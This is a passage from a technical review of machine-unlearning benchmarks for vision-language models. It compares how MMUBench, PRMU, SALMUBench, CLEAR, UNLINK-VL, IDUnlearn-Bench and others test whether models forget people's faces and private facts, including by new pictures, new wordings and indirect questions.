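Benchmarks of real knowledge have to avoid exposing private individuals, so they mostly use famous people. Neither they nor the benchmarks that use invented people test whether a model can forget an obscure real person whose data entered the model in pretraining.

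### Working without a reference model

*Single Image Unlearning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMUBench before most of the invented-person benchmarks existed. The benchmark starts from 300 real concepts and keeps 20 that LLaVA recognises, including Donald Trump, Hello Kitty and Van Gogh's style. Each concept has at least 50 images, of which the unlearning method gets one. After unlearning, the model should no longer recognise Trump in pictures but still know that he was president.

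To find out how a model responds to people it doesn't know, Li and colleagues showed LLaVA 190 private photographs of people it could not have seen in pretraining. It gave vague or wrong answers, such as "man", "woman" or "John", so their unlearning method trains the model to give wrong names instead of refusing. This is an easy and sensible substitute for a reference model, but it covers only unfamiliar faces and doesn't show how a model that had never learned about Van Gogh would describe a painting. To measure how well the model keeps its other knowledge, they average its results on eight public tests of image understanding.

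Li and colleagues give an example of how connected real knowledge is. After the model had unlearned Trump, it misidentified his wife Melania in a family photograph, but it recognised her in a crop of her alone and recalled the marriage. They suggest that the model had used Trump's presence to identify her. Invented people like Gina Silva have no such connections.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *PRMU*, work on a larger scale, with 1,080 public figures from 74 countries and three levels of fame. GPT-5.4 wrote questions from their Wikipedia and Wikidata entries, and Chen and colleagues kept only those that Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered correctly, which left 50,649 text questions and 41,303 picture questions. This filter replaces a learning stage, but the three models they test are smaller and may not know everything the 32B model knows.

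In PRMU, an unlearning method receives the model, the person's name and one photograph, but none of the original training data. That is close to what a company would have after a deletion request. To run the usual methods, Chen and colleagues ask the original model to write biographies, facts and question-answer pairs about the person, and use these as the forget set. With gradient ascent on Qwen3-VL-8B, this forget set worked slightly better than Wikipedia text.

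They also select five similar people for each target, matched on occupation, nationality, birth year, fame and appearance. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to forget 150 people at once, these were some of the results:

| Questions to Qwen3-VL-8B, by name | Before | Gradient ascent | SGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, people to forget (ROUGE-L recall) | 0.777 | 0.593 | 0.399 |
| Open questions, similar people | 0.752 | 0.585 | 0.578 |
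| Open questions, unrelated people | 0.763 | 0.600 | 0.605 |
| Multiple choice, people to forget (accuracy) | 0.946 | 0.943 | 0.945 |

Gradient ascent hurt the model's answers about everyone by nearly the same amount. The drops were 0.167 for similar people and 0.163 for unrelated ones, although Chen and colleagues conclude that answers about similar people suffer significantly more. The last row shows that neither method noticeably changed multiple-choice accuracy, so the model could still pick out the facts that it no longer wrote down. Some of the questions may be guessable, and nobody knows how many without a reference model, but guessing seems unlikely to produce 94% accuracy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that scores based on written answers mainly measure suppression.

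Their own method, SGPE, projects its edits away from the directions that generic prompts use, which makes it a partial test of A3. The evidence is mixed. Without the projection, the model did worse on adversarial questions about similar people (0.716 against 0.743 by name) but better on ordinary ones (0.586 against 0.578 by name, and 0.473 against 0.346 by picture). SGPE adds its edit only when an input resembles the target, and it leaves the original weights unchanged. Anyone with access to the model could switch the edit off, so by design the method suppresses knowledge rather than removing it.

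Two further benchmarks start from what models already know: *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* and *PPU-Bench* (2026), which includes requests to delete only some of the facts about a person. The benchmarks of pretrained knowledge described so far handle the missing reference model as follows:

| Benchmark | What the model must forget | How researchers know it was there | Substitute for a reference model |
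|---|---|---|---|
| MMUBench, Li and colleagues | 20 concepts, by sight only | LLaVA recognises them | Answers about 190 private photographs |
| PULSE, Kawakami and colleagues | 20 celebrities | LLaVA-1.5-13B answers well about them | None |
| PRMU, Chen and colleagues | Up to 150 public figures at once | Qwen2.5-VL-32B answers the questions | None |
| GEMMU, Chew and colleagues | Part of a set of 139 concepts | The tested models score well beforehand | None |

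### Training the reference model from scratch

A researcher who does the pretraining can have both pretrained knowledge and a reference model. *SALMUBench* (Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez, 2026) did this for CLIP, the type of encoder in LLaVA. CLIP scores how well a picture and a caption match rather than writing answers.

One benchmark uses a "clean" model trained from scratch on about 400 million real picture-caption pairs and a "compromised" model trained from scratch on the same pairs plus 60,000 invented ones. The invented pairs link 774 invented people to names, phone numbers, jobs, bank details and other private facts. Training took about 65 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. Both models were trained with the same random seed, so the added data should account for nearly all the difference between them.

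The main test asks the model to find a picture's true caption among 2,001. The score is the average of 1 divided by the true caption's rank. The compromised model scored 0.236 and the clean model 0.001. An independent CLIP model that had never seen the invented people scored 0.004, so the score an unlearned model should reach doesn't depend much on the training run. On ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, the compromised model scored 63.8% and the clean model 63.3%, so leaving the private data out of pretraining barely affected general performance. Removing it afterwards may still lower performance more, because an unlearning method has to reach a similar model by small changes to the existing one.

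Another test shows why the clean model is useful. A simple classifier uses the model's similarity scores to tell true picture-caption pairs from shuffled ones. It was right 95.1% of the time with the compromised model and 60.2% with the clean one. Without a reference model, someone would probably have set the target for unlearning at 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. The clean model's extra ten points may come from names that fit a person's apparent background, since Selvas-Sala and colleagues gave each invented person a culturally consistent profile.

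Three of the nine unlearning methods, VLUnlearn, DELETE and CLIPErase, matched the clean model's score of 0.001 on the caption test and lost less than one point on ImageNet. So suppressing facts learned in pretraining does not always do much damage to a model's other abilities. These facts were as isolated as those about Gina Silva, which suggests that a fact's connections to other knowledge matter more than when the model learned it. However, an encoder may behave differently from a model that writes answers.

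The damage appeared closer to the target. DELETE and CLIPErase reduced the average similarity between the forgotten pictures and their captions to about 0.02, far below the clean model's 0.142. They also reduced it from 0.321 to about 0.02 for invented people who were not in the forget set. *Hubble* (2025) reports a comparable pattern in text-only language models, some of which had test passages inserted into their pretraining data. The three unlearning methods it covers also degraded the model on close neighbours of the forgotten passages.

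Selvas-Sala and colleagues didn't test relearning, which they list as future work. So even when a method matches the clean model on every score, a little fine-tuning might still recover the private facts.

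## Must a model forget the face, the facts, or both?

A model that writes answers, unlike the CLIP models in SALMUBench, can reveal a private fact when given either a person's picture or their name. Benchmark designers disagree about which of these unlearning should prevent, so the same score can count as a success in one paper and a failure in another.

### Three goals

Suppose Gina Silva, an invented astronomer in FIUBench, asks a company to delete her data. Ma and colleagues want the model to withhold her private details when it sees her portrait but still describe her face, which the user can already see. They worry that a passer-by might photograph her, or a security camera might record her, and a model could then supply her address.

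Ma and colleagues leave questions that identify a person by name to benchmarks for text-only models, but people also type questions into multimodal models without attaching a picture. A model could pass FIUBench and still output Gina's blood type when someone asks for it using her name.

Dontsov and colleagues want a model to forget both a person's face and their biography. They take the right to be forgotten to mean that a model must lose every trace of a person, whatever form the data took. After unlearning, a model tested on CLEAR should neither answer questions about an invented author nor recognise the author's face. Liu and colleagues set a similar goal for MLLMU-Bench.

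Huo and colleagues want the model to forget a person's face but keep the facts about them. After unlearning, the model should fail to recognise the person in pictures, still answer unrelated questions about those pictures, and still answer text questions about the person. They reason that the language model holds the facts, and that training on pictures adds links from visual patterns to those facts. Unlearning should undo only the links, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the person's pictures in training.

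This implies that Huo and colleagues' ideal reference model would have read about Gina but never seen her, whereas the one in CLEAR, by Dontsov and colleagues, has neither read about her nor seen her.

Erasing only the visual link makes sense for a politician whose biography is public but who doesn't want strangers to identify them from a photo. It makes much less sense for the people in MLLMU-Bench, one of the two benchmarks on which Huo and colleagues test their method. The profiles include salaries and medical conditions, and a method gets credit for leaving these details available to anyone who types the person's name.

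The table shows how each goal would classify the possible results for one private fact:

| Answer from the picture | Answer from the name | FIUBench | CLEAR | MMUnlearner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Success | Success | Failure |
| Wrong | Right | Success | Failure | Success |
| Right | Wrong | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Right | Right | Failure | Failure | Failure |

FIUBench can't distinguish the first two rows, because it never asks by name.

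### Telling association removal from concept removal

A benchmark can distinguish association removal from concept removal only if it tests the same fact both by picture and by name, as Chew and colleagues do in GEMMU. Their clearest example of association removal is RMU, after which Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 2.48% of the multiple-choice picture questions about the forgotten concepts and 83.91% of the name questions. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the figures were 1.66% and 76.88%. Huo and colleagues would count this as close to ideal, but it falls far short of CLEAR's goal.

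Chew and colleagues then label all nine methods by how far each score fell. Their figures match the percentage drop in the sum of a model's multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and ROUGE-L scores. For RMU, the picture total fell from 213.5 to 8.2 and the name total from 224.2 to 220.0. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B are below. The fourth column gives the same percentage drop for the concepts the model should keep.

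| Method | Picture drop, concepts to forget (%) | Name drop, concepts to forget (%) | Name drop, concepts to keep (%) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 96.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Association |
| SCRUB | 97.5 | 58.5 | −11.0 (a gain) | Association |
| Refusal training | 64.6 | 38.0 | 1.3 | Association |
| Gradient difference | 93.3 | 86.1 | 10.7 | Whole concept |
| MANU | 50.5 | 56.8 | 25.3 | Whole concept |
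| LLMU | 34.1 | 32.1 | 27.6 | Whole concept |
| Gradient ascent | 50.3 | 49.6 | 47.1 | Whole concept |
| NPO | 56.1 | 46.2 | 46.1 | Whole concept |
| KL minimisation | 2.4 | 3.1 | −0.1 (a gain) | Inconsistent |

The label "whole concept" is misleading for gradient ascent and NPO. Both lowered name scores almost as much for the concepts to keep as for the concepts to forget, so they damaged the model's knowledge in general. LLMU is only slightly more selective. Gradient difference fits the label best, although it lowered the model's multiple-choice accuracy on pictures of the concepts to keep from 86.7% to 56.7%.

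The label "association" covers very different results too. SCRUB removed more than half of the name score on Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger share than gradient ascent did, but only 15.2% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The label depends mostly on the gap between the two drops, so the name score is a better guide to whether private facts are still available by name.

Chew and colleagues interpret RMU's result to mean that the model no longer recognises the concept in a picture, but a score so far below chance could also come from a model that avoids the right answer or writes gibberish. Gibberish would break another of Huo and colleagues' conditions, that the model can still say what else is in the picture.

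### Unlearning from text alone or with pictures

The data used for unlearning is a separate choice from the goal. A company that receives a deletion request could train on text about the person, on pictures paired with questions, or on both. Text is easier to collect, so it would be convenient if text alone were enough.

On MLLMU-Bench, Liu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on LLaVA with 5% of the people in the forget set, once with text alone and once with pictures and their text. On multiple-choice questions, unlearning with pictures caused more forgetting when the question used a picture, and unlearning from text alone caused more when the question used a name.

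Text-only unlearning caused more forgetting on both open-ended and fill-in-the-blank questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that it disturbs the model's ability to follow instructions, which matters more when the model must write an answer, but they say they haven't found the root cause. The text-only model also wrote worse answers about retained people and celebrities, so some of the extra forgetting is probably general damage to the model.

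On this benchmark, gradient ascent damages the model generally, even when the method uses pictures. In the main LLaVA results, fill-in-the-blank accuracy fell by 8.6 points for the people to forget, 8.9 for the retained people and 8.7 for celebrities. Comparing two versions of such a method therefore gives little evidence of which one is better at making the model forget a particular person.

Huo and colleagues publish separate picture and name scores for MLLMU-Bench, which makes the same problem easier to see. They trained only on picture questions. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent:

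| Method | Forget set, picture | Forget set, name | Retain set, picture | Retain set, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.8 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 43.2 | 32.5 | 45.0 | 32.2 |
| Gradient difference | 40.0 | 33.6 | 44.3 | 31.5 |
| KL minimisation | 42.4 | 33.6 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| NPO | 43.2 | 33.6 | 45.2 | 32.2 |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2 | 34.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 |

Huo and colleagues conclude that the four standard methods remove textual knowledge fairly well but struggle with visual concepts. The retain-set results don't support the first claim, because the methods made the model worse at name questions generally. Gradient ascent lowered name accuracy by 5.9 points for the people to forget and by 5.3 points for everyone else, and the other three methods show the same pattern.

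MMUnlearner did forget selectively by picture, as picture accuracy fell 14.6 points on the forget set and 1.0 on the retain set. But it didn't keep the biographies intact, because name accuracy for the forgotten people fell 4.2 points. It came much closer to the stated goal on Qwen2-VL-7B, where picture accuracy for the forgotten people fell from 55.2% to 44.0% and name accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.4%.

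In these LLaVA results, the standard methods did more harm to name questions than to picture questions, even though they trained on pictures. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning* (2025), which introduced MANU, reports the reverse pattern. It attributes uneven forgetting to pictures and text activating different neurons, so a method that uses only one kind of input can miss the neurons that serve the other. This may well be right, but LLaVA learns MLLMU-Bench's facts poorly to begin with, and differences of a few points are weak evidence for either pattern.

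CLEAR directly compares unlearning with text, pictures and both, and Dontsov and colleagues conclude that using both works best. Their results are more mixed. DPO came closest to the reference model's forget metric of 0.19 when it used pictures alone (0.23, against 0.28 with both and 0.42 with text alone). NPO did reasonably well with text alone, but with both it destroyed the retained knowledge. Only LLMU and refusal training clearly forgot best with both, and their gains over pictures alone were 0.04 and 0.02.

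Such gains are too small to trust. In the main results, where the methods also unlearn both kinds of data, LLMU's forget metric is 0.25 instead of 0.33, and DPO's is 0.22 instead of 0.28. These differences between two reports of what seems to be the same experiment are larger than most of the differences the comparison is meant to measure.

The result for text alone is more consistent. The forget metric was 0.35 before unlearning, and it was higher after text-only unlearning with DPO, LLMU, refusal training and SCRUB. Two of the metric's three components come from picture tasks (multiple-choice questions about images, and captions), so the higher scores show that forgetting from text did little to stop the model from using pictures. Dontsov and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work on harmful output by Chakraborty and colleagues, which suggested that text-only unlearning was enough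 for multimodal models. *OFFSIDE*, which tests unlearning of rumours about 80 football players, also finds that removing text-based knowledge fails when the rumour involves a picture.

CLEAR's headline score therefore doesn't match its goal very well. Dontsov and colleagues want the model to forget the biography as well as the face, but the score is built mainly on picture tasks, so it can improve while the model still answers every question that mentions an author by name.

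### UMU-Bench and uneven forgetting

*UMU-Bench* tests each fact both by picture and by name, and treats uneven forgetting as a fault in itself. It calls the desired result modality alignment, meaning that the model forgets or keeps the same knowledge whichever way a user asks. The benchmark measures how far each score falls from the original model's, separately for picture and name questions and for multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended tasks. A method is misaligned if it causes a large drop on picture questions and a small one on name questions, or the reverse.

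Wang and colleagues compared three ways of unlearning on *UMU-Bench*. Text-only unlearning worked best on questions that named the person, and unlearning with pictures worked best on questions that showed a picture. A hybrid that trained on both text and pictures improved results on both kinds of question. On MLLMU-Bench, by contrast, text-only gradient ascent worked best on written answers whether the question identified the person by name or by picture.

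The hybrid method weights the text loss by $\alpha$ and the picture loss by $\beta$. Wang and colleagues varied the ratio of these weights for gradient ascent and gradient difference. Balanced weights made forgetting more even and training more stable, while extreme ratios led to poor convergence and weaker unlearning. Refusal training and KL minimisation caused the most forgetting, especially on long written answers, while gradient difference and NPO preserved more of the model's other knowledge.

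A high alignment score doesn't mean that a method works, because methods that forget nothing or ruin the model are also perfectly aligned.

### UNLINK-VL: crossing the two choices

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, published in August 2026, introduces UNLINK-VL, the most systematic test of this question. The benchmark varies the kind of unlearning data and the kind of test question independently. This matters in practice because a deletion request may identify a person by name while later users show the model a photograph, or the reverse.

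UNLINK-VL uses 250 real targets, including people, landmarks, organisations, countries, films, albums and games. To ensure that models knew the targets before unlearning, it includes only those that two model families, Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, both recognised by name and by picture. Each target has two pictures that passed this check, one for unlearning and one for testing, so a model can't succeed by learning to fail on one particular image.

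The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Taylor Swift, place of birth, West Reading). Each fact becomes a pair of questions with the same answer. One names Taylor Swift, and the other shows her picture and asks about "the person in the image". There are four test sets:

- The forget set has 11,906 direct questions about the 250 targets.
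- The rewrite set has 11,906 rewordings of those questions, written by GPT-4o.
- The multi-hop set has 3,398 questions that chain two facts. A question of this kind might ask which state Taylor Swift's birthplace is in.
- The retain set has 20,351 questions about 500 related entities, which passed the same recognition check.

The original pretraining data was not available, so the researchers had one model from each family write passages from the Wikidata facts about the targets. For each family, this produced 13,173 true passages, as many false ones, and 10,000 refusals. Gradient ascent and NPO push down the true passages, DPO teaches the model to prefer the false ones, and refusal training uses the refusals. Each of the four methods ran with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, both on text alone and on passages that replace the name with a picture, which gives eight runs for each kind of unlearning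 data.

Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.1% of the forget-set questions correctly by name and 82.6% by picture. Because these starting points differ, the paper measures forgetting as the relative drop in accuracy:

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

For example, text-only NPO with full fine-tuning cut accuracy on name questions from 85.1% to 49.8%, a relative drop of 41.5%. On picture questions, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 71.0%, or 14.0%. The difference of 27.4 points is the forgetting that failed to carry over. Averaging the published accuracies over the eight runs in the same way gives:

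| Unlearning data | Forgetting on name questions | Forgetting on picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 29.8% | 8.5% |
| Pictures with text | 19.1% | 31.3% |

Text-only unlearning loses 21.2 points of forgetting when users switch to pictures, and unlearning with pictures loses 12.2 points when they switch to names. Text-only unlearning lost more in all eight comparisons. It also lost more on Qwen3-VL-32B, at 14.0 to 16.2 points compared with 6.3 to 10.3, although that model was tested only with LoRA.

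In one printed example, after text-only gradient ascent with full fine-tuning, the model replied that it was not sure where Taylor Swift was born, but it answered "Reading, Pennsylvania" when given her picture.

The retain set makes the result for text-only unlearning look even worse. On picture questions, the eight runs lowered accuracy by an average of 7.1 percentage points for the targets and 8.1 points for the related entities that the model was supposed to keep, so there is no sign that text-only unlearning made the model forget the targets in particular on these questions. Unlearning on pictures lowered accuracy on name questions by 16.3 points for the targets and 8.7 for the related entities, so about half of the drop for the targets was specific to them.

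The late recognition of pictures that Venhoff and colleagues found in LLaVA-type models may explain why forgetting carries over better in one direction. Text-only unlearning may mainly change the early layers, before the model has recognised a picture, and so have little effect on picture questions. Unlearning with pictures would have to change later layers, which name questions also pass through. UNLINK-VL doesn't test this explanation, and Venhoff and colleagues found exceptions to late recognition among newer models.

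UNLINK-VL has no run that unlearns from text and pictures together, the option that did best in *UMU-Bench*, and no reference model to show what score an unlearned model should reach. Even after the strongest run, NPO with full fine-tuning on pictures, accuracy on picture questions was 45.2%. That run also lowered the model's score on the related entities by 14.7 points.

The same run was less effective on the rewrite and multi-hop sets. Accuracy on reworded picture questions fell from 79.4% to 53.8%, a relative drop of 32.2%, compared with 45.3% on the direct questions. Accuracy on two-step questions fell from 66.9% to 50.7%, a relative drop of 24.2%. After unlearning, the model was therefore better at the two-step questions than at the direct ones, although it had been worse at them before. Some of the two-step answers may be easier to guess, since there are fewer plausible states or countries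 than towns. If that doesn't explain the result, the model must still be able to use facts that it no longer gives when asked directly.

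## Does forgetting hold for new pictures, new wordings and indirect questions?

UNLINK-VL, from *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tests forgetting on pictures and wordings that the unlearning method never used. Most multimodal benchmarks instead score forgetting on the same pictures and questions that the method trained on, so a good score may mean only that the model now fails on those examples.

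Chew and colleagues checked eight earlier benchmarks for this flaw. They report that FIUBench, CLEAR, UMU-Bench, PULSE and OFFSIDE all test on the training examples. MMUBench, MLLMU-Bench and PEBench hold out some examples of what the model must forget, but none of what it must keep. Their judgment of FIUBench is a little harsh, since more than half of its retained questions are not used in unlearning with gradient difference.

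Testing on training examples is less of a problem when the information to be forgotten is an exact string. A credit card number has only one form, so if a model no longer produces it, the owner arguably has what they wanted. But a face can appear in many photographs, with different lighting, angles, ages and backgrounds. If a method teaches a model to fail on Gina Silva's one portrait in FIUBench, someone with another photograph of her may still get her address from the model.

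### What happens with unseen pictures

MMUBench shows the problem most clearly, because its methods get only one picture of each concept. When Li and colleagues made LLaVA forget Donald Trump, all four methods scored 100% for forgetting on the training picture. These are the forgetting scores on unseen pictures, based on exact match:

| Method | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58.3% | 10.7% |
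| Gradient ascent | 36.3% | 24.7% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 33.0% | 17.3% |
| Li and colleagues' own method | 99.0% | 90.0% |

The gradient ascent figure for the 7B model is puzzling because Li and colleagues also write that this model always answered with blanks or repeated tokens. Those answers should count as complete forgetting unless the repeated word was Trump's name. The gap for refusal training doesn't have this problem, and it is very large on the 13B model.

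MLLMU-Bench has a separate test set for the people in the forget set. Liu and colleagues used Arc2Face, an image generator that preserves a person's facial identity, to redraw the 500 portraits in new poses. GPT-4o reworded the questions or wrote new ones from the same profiles. Human experts checked that each new portrait still looked like the original person, because a model that failed to recognise a poor likeness would seem to have forgotten the person. Huo and colleagues found inconsistent likenesses in CLEAR's generated photographs, so a test on new pictures would be harder to interpret there.

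These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after gradient ascent, with 5% of the people in the forget set:

| Questions | Multiple choice | ROUGE-L | Blanks filled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, original form | 51.7% → 44.4% | 0.645 → 0.485 | 25.8% → 17.2% |
| Forget set, new poses and wordings | 47.9% → 38.4% | 0.539 → 0.384 | 23.0% → 16.5% |
| Retain set | 46.1% → 39.1% | 0.632 → 0.495 | 27.8% → 19.0% |

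The scores fell about as much on the new versions as on the originals, but they also fell about as much for the people the model was supposed to remember. General damage of this kind carries over to new pictures, so the drop on the new versions is not good evidence that the forgetting generalises.

Before any unlearning, the other model, Idefics2-8B, filled in 44.8% of the original blanks but only 25.0% of the reworded ones, so much of what it had learned was tied to particular wordings. Gradient ascent then removed about a third of its correct answers on the original blanks, whether the forget set had 5, 10 or 15% of the people. On the reworded blanks, it removed 14%, 27% and 44% respectively. Those figures vary too much to show whether forgetting carries over to the reworded blanks.

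Some of the multiple-choice results for Idefics2 are probably copying errors, because six of them match LLaVA's to the hundredth of a point. With a 5% forget set, the two models have the same published test and retain scores before unlearning (47.86% and 46.11%), after gradient ascent and after KL minimisation.

GEMMU includes held-out examples for both the forget set and the retain set. Chew and colleagues found that testing on the training examples makes a method look better at both forgetting and retaining. In their example run, accuracy on the forget set was lower for the training examples than for the held-out ones, and accuracy on the retain set was higher. The gap was much larger for picture questions than for name questions.

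GEMMU's test questions use new pictures and new wordings, and the multiple-choice ones may also have different wrong options in a different order. Any of these changes could cause a gap on picture questions. But name questions also get new wordings and options, so the extra gap on picture questions probably comes from the new pictures.

The average size of the gap isn't clear, because Chew and colleagues plot it for selected runs and report only held-out scores in their main results. They chose each method's settings by its scores on the training examples, since the five training pictures of each concept were too few to split again. That could favour settings that overfit and so widen the gap.

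CoVUBench gives the opposite result. Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026), in *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, invented 20 characters and logos and generated each in many forms, such as a cartoon, an action figure or a T-shirt print. After the learning stage, LLaVA-1.5-7B produced 99.9% of the keywords on the training questions and 99.0% on held-out ones, so it had learned the characters and not just particular pictures of them. The researchers then tested five unlearning methods on two models, and in eight of the ten runs the model forgot slightly more on the held-out examples than on the training examples. For example, gradient ascent on LLaVA-1.5-7B removed 82.1% of the keywords on the forget set and 86.4% on the held-out questions.

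The variety of the pictures may explain the difference between these benchmarks. A method trained on one picture of Trump can meet its objective by changing only how the model responds to that picture. When the pictures show a character in many settings, the easiest change may be to how the model responds to the character in general. But none of these experiments varies the number of pictures while keeping everything else the same, and CoVUBench's default forget set is just 5% of the data, or about one concept out of 20.

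Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, used far more pictures. They used 500 photographs of each of ten celebrities, set aside a fifth for testing, and had Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget three of the people. They asked for the name in the original wording, then in a paraphrase, and then asked questions that the model could answer by confirming or denying an identity. The last type matters because a model trained not to produce a name may still recognise the person when the user supplies it. In their review of methods, they write that changing only the vision encoder tends to work better on such questions than fine-tuning the whole model.

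### IDUnlearn-Bench: forgetting a person as a whole

Questions that use new photographs or wordings are still direct requests for a fact. Someone trying to identify a person might instead start from an address, a masked medical record or the name of a friend. Sun, Li and colleagues designed IDUnlearn-Bench to test these indirect routes, and published it in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* in September 2026. They base it on European and Californian privacy law, which defines personal information by its link to an identifiable person. On that view, deletion fails if someone can still work out who the person is from the information left in the model.

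The benchmark has 60 invented people, each with 25 attributes and about 24 images. Six images show the person's face, four show fingerprints, and the other 14 are documents and scenes with other people. The documents include travel, financial, employment, vehicle and medical records, and some have a second version with the name removed. One of the people is Anna Schmidt, whose friend Maria Rodriguez also has a profile.

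In the learning stage, Sun and colleagues trained six models on about 167 direct questions per person, such as what Anna's ID number is or who appears in a picture of her. All six models could then answer at least 98% of the attribute questions about the five people they would later have to forget, so a low score after unlearning can't be due to failed learning.

The evaluation has 81 questions per person, or 4,860 in all, which the models never see in training. They fall into four families:

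- **Attribute access** (42 questions) asks for a fact, given the person's name, face or fingerprint.
- **Identity access** (22 questions) runs the other way and asks who the person is, given a fact, a document or a picture. Half of these questions use masked or contextual evidence.
- **Identity binding** (8 questions) shows two pieces of evidence, such as a face and a fingerprint, and asks whether they belong to the same person.
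- **Identity reconstruction** (9 questions) combines clues, for instance by asking for a related person and giving one of that person's attributes to narrow the choice.

A reply counts as correct if it contains the stored answer, regardless of capitalization. This rule accepts full sentences as well as single words, but it can also accept wrong replies when the stored answer is short. For example, if the stored answer is "male", "female" counts as correct.

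### Can someone still reconstruct the person?

In Sun and colleagues' main example, Qwen3-VL-2B had to forget five people. Gradient difference reduced its score on attribute questions from 98.57% to 44.76%, but its score on reconstruction questions fell only from 77.78% to 73.33%, or from 35 to 33 correct answers out of 45. They conclude that relations between people can be used to recover facts that the model no longer gives directly.

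Interpreting the 73.33% requires knowing how many of these questions a model could answer without having learned about the people. The paper gives two incompatible figures for the untrained Qwen3-VL-2B. In the results for forgetting five people, it scores 27.78%, which would be 12.5 correct answers out of 45. In the results for forgetting one person, it answers about 57% of all 540 reconstruction questions correctly. The fine-tuned model's totals are identical in both sets of results, so the 27.78% is probably the mistake.

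Another result supports this. R2MU, which disrupts the model's internal representations, returned Qwen3-VL-2B almost to its untrained scores on the other three families and left its reconstruction score at 60%. If an untrained model scores about 57%, most of the 73.33% score after gradient difference is not evidence of remaining knowledge. The three versions of MMUnlearner, which scored between 46.67% and 55.56%, would be at or below the untrained level.

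Qwen3-VL-4B provides much better evidence, because its untrained scores are low and consistent. The first three columns of figures are for the five people to forget:

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Attribute access (%) | Identity access (%) | Reconstruction (%) | Attribute access, retained people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5 | 20.9 | 24.4 | 9.5 |
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
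| Gradient ascent | 86.7 | 62.7 | 64.4 | 99.4 |
| Gradient difference | 80.0 | 68.2 | 77.8 | 88.7 |
| MMUnlearner, language model only | 44.8 | 49.1 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
| MMUnlearner, vision encoder only | 50.5 | 55.5 | 48.9 | 89.8 |
| R2MU | 12.4 | 20.9 | 24.4 | 9.1 |

When MMUnlearner changed only the language model, it more than halved attribute access for the forgotten people and did little harm to the others, a good result by the standards of most benchmarks. But the model did as well on reconstruction as before unlearning, at about three times the untrained level. It also gave correct answers to every question about related people that it had answered correctly before. R2MU is the only method in the table that reached the untrained level, and it did so by erasing knowledge of the retained people as well.

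Some of the surviving knowledge may be legitimate. If Maria Rodriguez's records mention her friendship with Anna, a model that never trained on Anna's records could still learn about the friendship from Maria's. A reference model, trained only on the retained people, would show how often this happens. Sun and colleagues trained such models because their version of NPO requires one, but they don't report the models' benchmark scores.

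Studies of other models also find that indirect questions recover facts after unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), which covers text-only models, reports that for five unlearning methods, multi-step questions recovered more forgotten facts than direct ones on most of the models tested. In MMUBench, Li and colleagues observed that after gradient ascent with a KL penalty, LLaVA avoided Trump's name but could still give correct facts in answer to multi-step questions.

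### Asking in reverse, or by another route

Unlearning in IDUnlearn-Bench uses direct questions, most of which go from a person to a fact. Sun and colleagues tested what happens in the other direction. They took the pairs of people and attributes that a model could connect both ways before unlearning, and checked them again after MMUnlearner had changed the language model:

| Model | Person to attribute | Attribute to person |
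|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 16.67% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.00% | 100.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.00% | 60.00% |

The 8B model almost never stated a forgotten person's address, but it could often name the person when given the address. Naming the person is the more useful ability for someone who finds an unsigned document. Each percentage is based on only five forgotten people and at most a few dozen pairs, and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, retaining no reverse answers.

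Some facts were also recovered more often than others after unlearning. Sun and colleagues counted an attribute as recovered if the model gave it through any of the available routes, and averaged over 15 runs of MMUnlearner on five models. Gender was recovered in 100% of cases, medication in 98.67% and nationality in 82.67%. Unique details were recovered far less often, with 30.67% for ID numbers, 32.00% for addresses and 41.33% for birth dates.

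The high figures are mostly what guessing would produce. The correct answer for medication is "None" for 41 of the 60 people, so a model that had learned only about the retained people would score well by giving that answer. Gender is even easier to guess, since a model that chose at random separately for a name, a face and a fingerprint would get at least one of the three right 87.5% of the time, even without the flaw in the scoring rule. Sun and colleagues recognise that the model keeps common answers because retained people share them, and say that a recovered attribute alone doesn't show that the model remembers the individual.

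The lower figures are therefore more worrying. Nobody could guess Anna's 18-digit ID number from her name or face, so a model that still produces such a number in almost a third of cases must still hold the link between the person and the number.

How much a model appears to have forgotten depends heavily on how it is tested. After MMUnlearner changed the language model in Qwen3-VL-2B, the model was tested on attributes it had previously known and was meant to forget. It still gave 24.64% of them when asked by name, 55.07% when shown a face and 40.58% when shown a fingerprint. It gave 71.01% through at least one of these routes, so a benchmark with only name questions would have missed nearly two thirds of the attributes the model could still give.

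### Forgetting one person or five

Sun and colleagues also report that more knowledge remains after forgetting five people than after forgetting one. They tested this with MMUnlearner, again changing only the language model. Across five models and four families of questions, scores on questions about the forgotten people were higher after forgetting five in 16 of 20 comparisons. On Qwen3-VL-2B, attribute access was 14.29% after forgetting one person and 40.00% after forgetting five. They conclude that tests with one person systematically underestimate what remains.

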